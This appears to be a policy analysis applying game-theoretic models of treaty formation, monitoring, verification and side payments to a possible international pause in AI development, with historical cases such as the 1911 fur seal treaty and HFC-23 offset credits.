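With c/b = 3.5, N can be at most four. In a group of four, each punisher gets 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving. In a group of five, each gets 1.5 by forgiving, so the group forgives. A patient country in the group of four does better by complying than by cheating. If it cheats, it gets 3 that year and −2.5 in the year it makes amends, a total of 0.5, compared with 1 for two years of compliance.

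Barrett also checked whether a few members could punish a violator while the rest kept cooperating. This doesn't help, because those still cooperating would do better if everyone forgave the violator.

With only two rivals, the punisher has no reason to forgive early. In the prisoner's dilemma table with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gets 5 while the violator makes amends and only 3 if it forgives. In an AI race, the violator is more likely to be the problem, because making amends means letting its rival move ahead for a while. A state may refuse if it thinks that lead could become permanent.

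Governments may also forgive less readily than Barrett assumes, since they may want to protect their reputations or satisfy angry voters. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) reports a laboratory experiment that gave very limited support to two of his predictions, one of which was that the number of cooperating parties does not depend on the size of the group.

Barrett concludes that a treaty that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating, because the worst a member can do inside the treaty is what it would do outside. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, argues that compliance may be the harder problem. A country that openly stays out loses the others' restraint immediately, while a cheat keeps benefiting from it until the others find out. In the treaty with four members, a member that leaves openly gets 0, but one that cheats gets 3 a year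 until the others notice. If they notice after a year and then stop abating for good, a member needs a discount factor of at least 2.5/3, or about 0.83, to prefer compliance. Harstad's view seems to fit AI better, since companies can race unseen for a while.

Harstad adds that parties can act in advance to reduce the temptation to break a treaty. A country with plenty of wind power gains less by exceeding an emissions limit, so the best treaty may require more wind power than would otherwise make sense.

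Unlike Barrett, Finus thinks that non-compliance with treaties is the rule. He points to more than 300 known violations a year of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species.

### Depth and breadth

In the analysis so far, each country either abates or does not. In practice, negotiators also choose how much abatement a treaty requires, and a treaty that requires less may attract more members.

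A model that Harstad uses shows why. Suppose that each unit a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and that cutting x units costs the country x²/2, after subtracting its own benefit. In a coalition of m members that maximises its joint payoff, each member cuts m − 1 units and gets a payoff of (m − 1)²/2. If one member leaves, the remaining m − 1 cut only m − 2 units each, and the leaver gets (m − 1)(m − 2) without cutting anything. A member therefore does at least as well by staying only if m is 3 or less. In a coalition of four, a member gets 4.5 by staying and would get 6 by leaving.

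Making cuts cheaper or more valuable does not change this number, because it scales both payoffs equally. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi, 2002) solved the standard version of the model and found that stable treaties have two, three or four signatories whenever there are at least five countries. Real treaties often have far more, and economists have called this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements".

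One explanation is that real treaties require little of their members. Suppose the members of a treaty with m members set their cuts by counting the benefits to each other at only a fraction w of their true value. Each member then cuts w(m − 1) units, and the treaty can hold up to 1 + 2/w members.

| Weight on others' benefits (w) | Largest stable treaty | Cut by each member | Payoff to each member |
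|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 38 |

A lower w makes each member cut less in a treaty of a given size, but it also allows more members to join, which gives everyone a reason to cut more. In this example the two effects cancel exactly, and every member gains from having more partners. A treaty in which 21 members counted each other's benefits in full would give each member 200, but it would not be self-enforcing.

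Harstad thinks such a low weight may result when countries negotiate by each proposing their own contribution, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, likewise finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that sets the best level of effort everyone will accept, although he has to weaken the usual rationality assumption to get this result.

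A shallow treaty is better than a deep one only if there are more parties to attract. In Harstad's model, two countries that count each other's benefits in full cut one unit each, and each gets a payoff of 0.5. If they count only half, each cuts half a unit and gets 0.375, and no other country joins to make up the difference. Two AI leaders would therefore have little reason to settle for a shallow agreement. A shallow limit could also fail completely if AI becomes dangerous below the level it allows. But a strict limit that leaves out one reckless developer could also fail.

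### Waiting until enough others have joined

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until a certain number of countries have joined. This gives parties to a stag hunt the assurance they need, because a country can sign early without the risk of having to hold back while too few others do.

In theory the clause can also stop free riding. If the treaty requires all 100 countries to join, each knows that refusing would cut its payoff from 96.5 to 0, so all of them sign. But if one refused anyway, the other 99 would do better to drop the clause and go ahead, because each would then get 95.5 instead of 0. By Barrett's reasoning, the clause is believable only if it requires four members, because only then would the other signatories give up if one country stayed out.

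Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum their clauses require. He suspects that such clauses mostly help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riders. In a race with two or three leaders, a clause that requires all of them to join would be easier to believe, since each may be unwilling to hold back while another races ahead.

### Models that allow larger coalitions

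Barrett's small numbers depend heavily on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. He assumes that the remaining members will do whatever is then best for them as a group. Chander and Tulkens (2009), in *Cooperation, stability, and self-enforcement in international environmental agreements*, favour the gamma core, a different concept of stability, which assumes that if any country or group leaves, the remaining members break up and each acts alone. A country that leaves the treaty of 100 then gets 0 instead of 99, so it stays. If 60 countries left together, they would get 56.5 each, which is also less than the 96.5 each gets by staying.

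This assumption seems implausible for most environmental treaties, because the 99 remaining countries would each give up 95.5 over one departure. It is more plausible in a race when the country that leaves is a leader, since the others may be afraid to hold back without it. They would be less likely to react this way if a minor developer left.

Governments may also think further ahead than those in Barrett's model. In Harstad's model, the largest stable coalition has three members if none of them foresees further exits. A member of a coalition of five gets 8. If it left and the other four stayed, it would get 12. But a coalition of four is unstable, so another member would leave too, and the first would get only 6. A member that foresees this stays, which makes five a stable size. By the same reasoning, six and seven are unstable, eight is stable, and there are larger stable sizes beyond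 that. It is reasonable to expect a foreign ministry to look a move or two ahead, but the larger coalitions depend on every member correctly predicting a long chain of exits.

In Battaglini and Harstad's (2016) model, as Harstad summarises it, the members choose how long a treaty lasts. The treaty limits emissions but leaves each country to decide how much to invest in green technology. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a lower limit at the next negotiation. Countries that expect this pressure invest little when a negotiation is near, which economists call a hold-up problem.

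The prospect of low investment helps keep members in the treaty. If one country stays out, the others sign for only one period, hoping it will join next time. Because they will negotiate again soon, they invest little, emissions stay high, and the country that stayed out suffers along with everyone else.

The number of members this can hold depends on a ratio, χ, which compares how fast costs rise as a country builds more green technology with how fast they rise as it uses less energy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest stable coalition has 21 members if χ is 1, four if χ is 2, and three if χ is 10. When χ is high, new technology contributes little to the solution, so a period of low investment does little harm to the country that stayed out.

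Adding time and technology to the model isn't enough to produce these larger coalitions. Harstad shows that the limit is still three if the treaty's length is fixed, or if the treaty covers investment as well as emissions. Eichner and Kollenbach also got small coalitions when they changed the timing of investment so that the hold-up problem disappeared.

A treaty would plausibly leave investment to its members, as the Kyoto and Paris climate treaties both did. The members seem less likely to accept a bad period to bring in one more country, and would do so only if that country mattered enough. In an AI race close to its decisive stage, the parties may not have time for such a period.

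Most models also allow only one treaty at a time, which Harstad considers unreasonable. He cites work by Asheim and colleagues in which two treaties achieve more than one. In the linear example with 100 countries, 25 treaties of four countries each could in principle bring about full cooperation. If a country left its treaty, its three partners would stop abating, and its payoff would fall from 96.5 to 96. That loss is only 0.5, so a fairly small rise in the cost of abating would undo all 25 treaties.

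## Monitoring and the time left to respond

Barrett's small treaties hold because everyone notices at once when a member stops abating. Rivals in AI might notice cheating late or not at all, since a company can train a new model in a building that looks like any other data centre. Monitoring gathers information about what the parties do, and verification uses it to judge whether they comply. Even a correct judgement is useless if the cheat has already won. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) recalls that a US assessment of START, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Detection must be likely and early enough for the response to remove the gain from cheating.

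### How late is too late

In the repeated game, the yearly payoffs were 5 for racing alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R) and 1 for mutual racing (P). At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survived a detection lag of six years but not seven. Cheating yields a discounted average of 2.87 a year with a six-year lag, just below the 3 from restraint, and 3.09 with a seven-year lag. At a discount factor of 0.8, the longest lag restraint can survive is three years.

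The lag lasts until the response takes effect. An inspector who finds a violation after five years is too late if governments then spend two years arguing about the evidence and restarting their own programmes.

Inspectors may also get lucky early. Suppose they have the same chance, q, of discovering a violation in each year. Restraint then holds if

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)),

which is 11 percent in the example. At that rate they need nine years on average, which is longer than the six-year limit on a fixed lag. But they discover some violations in the first year, and a cheat loses more from early punishment than it gains when punishment comes late.

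Fairly weak monitoring can therefore deter a party that does this calculation. It protects much less against a party that cheats anyway, which would have a 49 percent chance of going unnoticed for six years. The calculation also assumes that a cheating party cannot win permanently before the others respond.

### False alarms

Monitoring can also accuse the innocent. McEvoy and Stranlund study an environmental treaty whose members pay an outside agency to audit them at random and fine violators. Let π be the chance of an audit, ρ₁ the chance that an audit condemns an honest member, and ρ₂ the chance that it clears a violator. Members comply if

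π × fine × (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≥ gain from cheating.

Suppose a country gains 2.5 by cheating and the fine is 10. If audits are perfect, the agency has to audit each member with a probability of 25 percent to deter cheating. If 10 percent of audited honest members are wrongly found guilty and 20 percent of audited cheats are missed, the probability has to be 36 percent. When the two error rates add up to 1, no amount of auditing deters cheating, because an honest member is as likely to be fined as a cheat.

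Errors make monitoring more expensive, and members will pay for it only if they gain more from the treaty than monitoring costs them. McEvoy and Stranlund find that costly monitoring tends to make treaties larger, since more countries have to abate before each member recovers its payment. Two rivals can't enlarge their treaty this way because they have no other country to recruit. In Barrett's two-country example, each country gained 0.5 from the treaty, so neither would pay more than 0.5 for monitoring.

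Rival states have no agency to fine them, so their main penalty for cheating is to start racing again, which hurts both of them if the alarm was false. Suppose that each year brings a 5 percent chance of a false alarm that restarts the race for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total value of restraint falls from 30 to about 24. A more sensitive alarm catches more cheating, but it also ends more agreements that both sides were keeping. States would probably do better to answer a first alarm with a closer inspection and restart the race only after confirming a violation, provided the inspection leaves enough time to respond.

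### Why states keep inspectors out

It is puzzling that rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms if a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending in 2016 at 2.2 percent of world output, most of it not limited by any agreement. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn about more than violations, such as how to attack a base they are checking for banned missiles.

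In their model, state B could arm and state A wants to prevent it. The two share benefits worth 1 each period, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A secret attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Success reveals itself, and A notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Let G be what B gains by being armed instead of punished, and let S be what a deal saves both sides compared with punishment. B will keep a deal without inspectors if A offers it enough and

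δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Suppose being armed is worth 9.5 to B, and a war would leave B with 1.5 and A with 5.5. Then G is 8 and S is 3. If λ is 0.2 and k is 0.1, A must notice at least 37 percent of unsuccessful attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites may meet it for warships, which are large and don't look like anything civilian, but probably not for cyber weapons.

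If A's own intelligence falls short, B has to admit inspectors, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. B could expect 0.9 × (0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 1.5) − 0.1 ≈ 2.7 if it expelled the inspectors and armed. A deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 7.3 for A. But A could take all of this period's benefits and attack in the next, using what the inspectors had learned. If such an attack is worth W, this plan is worth 1 + 0.9W, which exceeds 7.3 when W exceeds 7.0. No deal is possible if inspections raise the value of an attack from 5.5 to more than 7.0.

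Without the security requirement, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could make itself transparent enough that it could not arm unnoticed. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003 as one of their main cases. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use information from inspections to overthrow it. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's earlier work, so the lack of evidence for continuing programmes did not reassure the US government. The war that followed left both governments worse off than a verified deal would have.

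Iraq is an imperfect example because it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which may have given it a second reason to restrict inspections. Coe and Vaynman also rely heavily on what policymakers believed and said, and officials who oppose any limits can cite military secrets as easily as those who want limits. The three settings they examine (Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but it didn't necessarily cause 40 percent of all arming.

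States sometimes accept inspectors, so secrecy can't always be decisive. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible.

Negotiators can also choose limits that require less access. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can check the production ban at a few large plants, but they might need to enter many military bases to check the weapons ban. An AI agreement could similarly confine large training runs to buildings that hold no military secrets, and let inspectors report only whether a developer stayed within the limit. Both steps should be easier in a country where private companies own the data centres and the press is free than in one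 where the army runs the data centres.

Selective inspection fails when any access that would expose cheating would also expose too much other information. This could happen in AI, because the training records that prove a company's compliance may also teach a rival how to train the same model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) also notes that almost all technology has civilian uses that states don't want to limit. For example, a data centre may train a dangerous model one month and serve ordinary customers the next.

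### A pause that runs out of time

Gan asks how long two countries would keep up a pause if monitoring cost money. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas spreading from the leader, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a 12-month response window to discover the advance and restart.

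Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6, so it has good reason to restart once it discovers the advance. A secret advance doesn't pay if the chance of discovery in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.

The minimum probability of discovery is (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio that gives the minimum discount factor in the repeated game.

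If inspectors discover violations at a rate of v a month, the probability that they discover one within w months is 1 − exp(−vw), which reaches 32 percent when vw is 0.383. Monitoring at rate v costs each country 27v. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so v can be at most about 0.0556. For a 32 percent chance of discovery, the response window w therefore has to be at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

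At the start of the pause, the 12-month window is long enough. But both countries keep adding chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later has more computing power and so catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after that cost |
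|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing gives each country a payoff of 1.0. The countries stop supporting the pause at month 18.9, when their payoff from it, after paying for monitoring, falls below that. Monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

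The next table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified amount of safety research | 25.5 |
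| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supported |

If monitoring costs half as much, both countries support the pause until month 31.8, which is as late as the model can test. After that, a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring.

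Rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and doesn't depend on copying. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the price of monitoring would make a pause possible between such rivals. If two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, and a pause is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive.

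These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and they are less robust than the result that the window shrinks. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The game also assumes milder dangers than the scenario does. With the scenario's 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Both countries then support the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 28 percent chance instead, they have less to gain from pausing, and support ends almost immediately, at month 0.1.

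In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader but still doesn't reach the final level of AI first. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and gets there at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. So although Gan also treats the moment of passing as decisive, cheating is tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because one country can use it to attack or coerce the other.

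Monitoring in this model can deter cheating even though it would miss most attempts. At the lowest level that deters, 68 percent of secret advances would succeed. Cutting that to 10 percent would require about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause and cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. Governments would therefore have to trust each other to calculate that cheating isn't worth the risk. Gan's model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the harm from secrets they might expose. If inspections helped a rival copy the leader's methods, they would shorten the window they are meant to protect.

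The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the longest pause possible in Gan's main example. It would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or some way to keep the time left to respond from shrinking.

### When a firm cannot restart

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can never restart once they stop. Only further progress is dangerous in the model, so the danger ends if both firms stop, and both keep earning profits from what they have already built.

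When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, even a firm whose rival has stopped would lose more from the added risk of going further than it would gain in profit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news that a firm has stopped reach its rival after a random delay. In their numerical example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Per unit of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm, stopping together is worth 10, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the delay averages more than 15 units. No equilibrium has both firms racing forever if the average delay is shorter, because a firm would do better by stopping first.

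Fifteen units is a surprisingly generous limit. It leaves only a 6 percent chance that the rival notices before a disaster, but stopping together is so much better than racing that even this chance is worth taking. If the technology were less dangerous, detection would have to be faster.

Each firm would still prefer to stop second, because it gains a small lead after its rival stops. This can keep both racing past the level at which they would stop with perfect information. When detection is fast, the lead is hardly worth waiting for, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

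Better monitoring can do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at all at about 8 percent. In the same example, the effect of the average delay is then:

- With a delay of more than about 2.3 units, the firms can stop at an agreed moment, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped is too dangerous.
- With a delay between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof. Neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
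- With a delay of less than about 0.6 units, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow.

A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that worked with slower monitoring. At higher levels of trust, the middle range disappears.

These results are a poor guide to a pause that either side can end. In Gan's model, a leader that discovers cheating can restart, so stopping first is less risky. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to restart could support earlier stopping, but could also keep a race going longer. Their model fits an agreement that dismantles chips better than one that only suspends training, which is easy to reverse. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a finished system poses no continuing danger. If it does, a firm already facing a severe risk has less to lose by going further, so a high but constant danger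 would not stop the race.

### What inspectors could check in AI

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* found that companies could sustain a slower pace if they revealed internal progress soon enough. Inspectors would need something observable to check, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing power in training as a stand-in for danger, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. The paper considers three aims: finding out where the computing power is, checking that known computing power is not running a large training job, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine.

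Monitoring could sensibly start with counting chips, since the largest models need great numbers of specialised ones. Inspectors could compare the chips they find with those a country has declared. A count would show roughly how much computing a party could do, but not what it uses the chips for, and it would miss chips at undeclared sites. Counting requires little new technology, but establishing how many chips each side already has is harder, because companies have bought and resold them for years without reporting to any international register.

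Few companies can make advanced chips, so their production and sales records should show how many exist and who first bought them. Chips become harder to trace with each resale, and these records don't cover factories that refuse to share them. Electricity records may also reveal an undeclared data centre, because a large one uses so much power that it is hard to hide. They don't show whether the chips there are being used to train a model or to run one for customers, and many small sites would be harder to spot than one large one. Governments and companies already hold much of this information, so the main obstacle is getting rivals to share it.

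Inspectors visiting a data centre could check the declared chips and see how they are connected, which would give some idea of whether the site could handle a large training run. They would learn little about what happens between visits. They would also need to know whether anyone had tampered with the equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to detect hidden backdoors in hardware on a large scale. Visits could probably begin before such methods are ready, provided the parties agree on how to protect customers' data and other secrets.

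Checks on reported training runs come closer to what an agreement would limit. A developer could keep records of a run and let inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether the results match. This would show whether the report is accurate, but it can't reveal a run the developer never reported. A limit on computing power would also miss progress from better methods that need less of it. Repeating parts of a run can cause false alarms, because chips don't always produce exactly the same result for the same calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to control such variation in a finished model, and how to account for computing power when machines duplicate each other's work. These checks look much less ready than counting chips, and a rival state would want to see them withstand determined attempts to fool them.

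Staff know things that no meter records, such as whether managers have started a secret project and what it is for, so interviews could uncover violations that leave few physical traces. But an employee may know only a small part of the work, lie out of loyalty, or fear punishment. Interviews and confidential reporting need no new technology and could start soon in countries where the law protects people who speak up. They would be much less reliable where the state runs the project and can silence its employees. The same 2025 report treats protecting whistleblowers from the state as a problem that verification has to solve.

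An evaluator embedded in a company could test new models before their release, which would shorten the time the company can race unseen. Evaluators might still miss a project in another building, and they need a way to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators suggests that individual companies can start doing this now. Admitting evaluators who report to a foreign rival would be a much bigger step, and no company has an obvious reason to take it without an agreement between governments.

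Several imperfect checks can make cheating much harder. If each of three independent checks misses 60 percent of violations, all three together miss only 0.6³ ≈ 22 percent. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because a party that hides a site from satellites will also keep it out of sales records and away from staff who might talk. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest party, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 percent. An agreement would therefore need a rule on how much evidence justifies a response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that combining methods badly can create new weaknesses, and that the field still has a limited understanding of how to combine them well.

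Chip counts could also help stop the window from shrinking. In Gan's model, the follower catches up faster each month only because its computing power keeps growing. If the agreement also stopped both sides from adding chips, the window would stay at about 12 months or slightly longer. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories and new data centres as well as training runs, and the cap would hold back ordinary uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

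## Side payments, trade penalties and threats

Monitoring can show who is breaking an agreement, but it gives a party no reason to join one that would leave it worse off. Other parties can penalize it for refusing or offer it a side payment, which is money, technology or access given in return for joining or complying.

### What a payment has to cover

Suppose that restraint by country B costs B 6, benefits B by 2 and benefits country A by 10. Without payment, B would lose 4 by holding back, so it refuses, even though the two countries together would gain 6. Any payment from A to B between 4 and 10 makes both better off. If A pays 7, each gains 3.

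The timing of the payment is harder to settle than the amount. If A pays 7 in advance, B can keep the money and carry on as before, which leaves B with 7 instead of 3. If A promises to pay afterwards, A can take the gain of 10 and then refuse to pay.

Instalments limit what either side can gain by cheating. Suppose the same exchange takes place every year, and each side ends it for good if the other cheats. If A pays at the start of the year, B can save 4 by cheating but loses 3 in every later year, so it complies if its discount factor is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If A pays at the end of the year, A is the side that can gain by cheating, and it needs a discount factor of at least 0.7. Lowering the payment from 7 to 5 would raise B's threshold to 0.8 and lower A's to 0.5.

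A payer is also safer if it can take the payment back. It might leave the money with a neutral bank until the year ends, or give B access to a service the payer can cut off instead of equipment that B keeps.

Side payments are harder to arrange when many countries share the benefit. If ten countries each gain 1 from B's restraint, none will pay the required 4 by itself, and each would rather the others paid, as expected from Olson's argument.

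### Why similar countries gain little from paying each other

Barrett asked in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) whether payments could enlarge the small treaties that his earlier models predicted. He found that payments alone hardly help when countries are similar, but that payments can sustain far more cooperation when countries differ strongly, as Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge recount in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2008).

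In the treaty with 100 similar countries, four signed and each got 0.5. Suppose these four try to pay a fifth to join. It gets 4 as an outsider and would get 1.5 as an unpaid member, so it wants 2.5 to join. If the four split this equally, each pays 0.625 but gains 1 from the fifth country's restraint, so its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.875. But any one of the four could then leave and get 4, because the four remaining members would be just enough to keep the treaty going.

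Now suppose that two rich countries each gain 3 from every country that abates, twenty poor countries gain nothing, and abating costs any country 3.5. If both rich countries abate, each gets 2.5. They can also pay each poor country 3.6 to abate. This costs each rich country 1.8 and brings it 3, a net gain of 1.2. If they pay all twenty, each rich country gets 2.5 + 20 × 1.2 = 26.5. If one rich country left, the other would gain only 3 from each country that abates, less than the 3.5 it costs, so it would stop abating and stop paying the poor countries. The one that left would get 0. A poor country can't replace a rich one here, because it gains nothing from abatement and so wouldn't pay others to abate.

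Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge found a similar pattern in a model where countries choose how much to emit. When countries differed only in the cost of cutting emissions, payments added little. As the treaty grew, low-cost countries had more to gain by leaving, and the money available to keep them did not grow as fast. When countries differed in how much damage they suffered, a bigger difference allowed a bigger treaty, but only one or two badly affected countries ever paid others to join. With three rich countries in the example above, two would keep paying if the third left, so the third would leave.

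The prospect of payment can also reduce participation. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe a 1997 model by Hoel and Schneider in which social norms lead some countries to join unpaid. Offering transfers made the largest stable treaty smaller, because countries that might have joined without payment had less reason to do so. Dong surveys this literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and finds that payments often help when countries differ, but that no general theoretical conclusion is possible yet.

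### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. The United States owned the Pribilof Islands and Russia the Commander Islands, and both killed seals on land. Canadian and Japanese crews mostly hunted in open water, according to Shirnina's *The Fur Seals of Early American Alaska*. Hunting at sea was wasteful. Many of the seals killed this way were females, often pregnant, and many wounded animals escaped or sank, according to the Alaska Fisheries Science Center.

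The United States could not protect the fur seals alone. It leased the Pribilof Islands to one company at a time and declared the eastern Bering Sea closed to all sealers, but *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, an account by the US ocean agency NOAA, says these steps led other nations to hunt offshore. The first company took about 2 million skins in twenty years, and the second took about 359,000 in the next twenty.

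In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban hunting fur seals at sea north of the 30th parallel. In return, *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911) gave Canada and Japan each 15 percent of the skins from the American islands and 15 percent of those from the Russian islands. Japan, which had a small breeding ground, gave 10 percent of its skins to each of the other three.

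The hunters who stopped therefore stood to gain if the herd recovered. If the Americans took 20,000 skins in a year, Canada and Japan would each receive 3,000, and if the catch tripled, they would each receive 9,000. The United States also paid Japan and Britain $200,000 each when the treaty began, as an advance that it recovered by keeping skins it would otherwise have owed them. If it stopped the killing to let the herd recover, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, which it could also recover from later skins. It could suspend this payment when the herd fell below 100,000.

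The treaty backed the payments with penalties. Any member's navy could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, although only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members closed their ports to hunters working in the protected waters and refused to import skins without an official mark. These restrictions made hunting much less attractive to a fifth country, which could no longer sell its catch in London, where the reference price for skins was set. Barrett's slides, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, list deterring entry by other countries as one of five reasons for the treaty's success, along with the ban, the sharing of the catch, the enforcement of participation, and the enforcement of compliance.

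The Pribilof herd was at a low of about 216,000 in 1912. NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) estimates that the herd took about forty years to grow from around 200,000 to near 1.5 million. The ban at sea was only one cause of this growth. Congress also stopped the American harvest for five years from 1912, and managers later protected females on land. The treaty lasted until 1941, a year after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

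This was a favourable case. Only four parties were involved, their interests differed in a way that left room for payment, and together they controlled both the breeding grounds and an important market. The American and Russian sealing leases were also ending, so neither government had to break a contract with a company that wanted to continue.

### Paying to destroy a gas

The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, let polluters in rich countries buy credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. Its most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22.

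Destroying one ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, each standing for a ton of carbon dioxide. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. At a hypothetical price of $10 a credit, a factory would recover the installation cost by destroying 116 tons. The twelve factories in the study produced an average of 386 tons each in 2002. At that rate, a factory would recover the cost in less than four months, or in about ten months after paying China's 65 percent tax on the revenue.

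According to a Macmillan textbook, the researcher Wara estimated that in some years companies earned more than twice as much from credits for the by-product as from the coolant itself. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The credit rules also seemed to determine how much coolant they made. Under a related scheme in Russia, projects raised their output of waste gas to record levels once producing more gas earned them more credits.

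Better estimates of what a factory would have emitted anyway may not solve this. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011), a comment on Schneider's article, describes a game in which the payer has full information and still pays. Suppose a new factory would emit 100 tons of a gas, or 5 with equipment to destroy it, and its owner could earn more from a clean project unless the factory received credits. The board that issues credits would prefer that the factory not exist, but once it does, the board has to choose between 100 tons and 5, so it issues the credits. The owner foresees this and builds the factory. Emissions are then 5 tons instead of 0, and the buyers of the 95 credits may emit another 95 tons elsewhere.

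Calel argues that announcing a refusal in advance wouldn't help, because nobody would believe it, and that repeating the game wouldn't help either. In practice, the payers did refuse in some cases. The rules excluded factories that had operated for less than three years between 2001 and 2004, and the European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. Calel suggests paying for the equipment directly from an international fund, which would remove most of the profit. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has such a fund.

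Munnings and colleagues dispute how much harm the credits did. Each factory's baseline stayed fixed while experts expected coolant production to grow, so factories also destroyed gas they received no credit for. Munnings and colleagues estimate that these uncredited cuts nearly equalled the undeserved credits, so the two together had little effect on total emissions. The estimate depends on what the factories would have done without the scheme, which nobody could observe.

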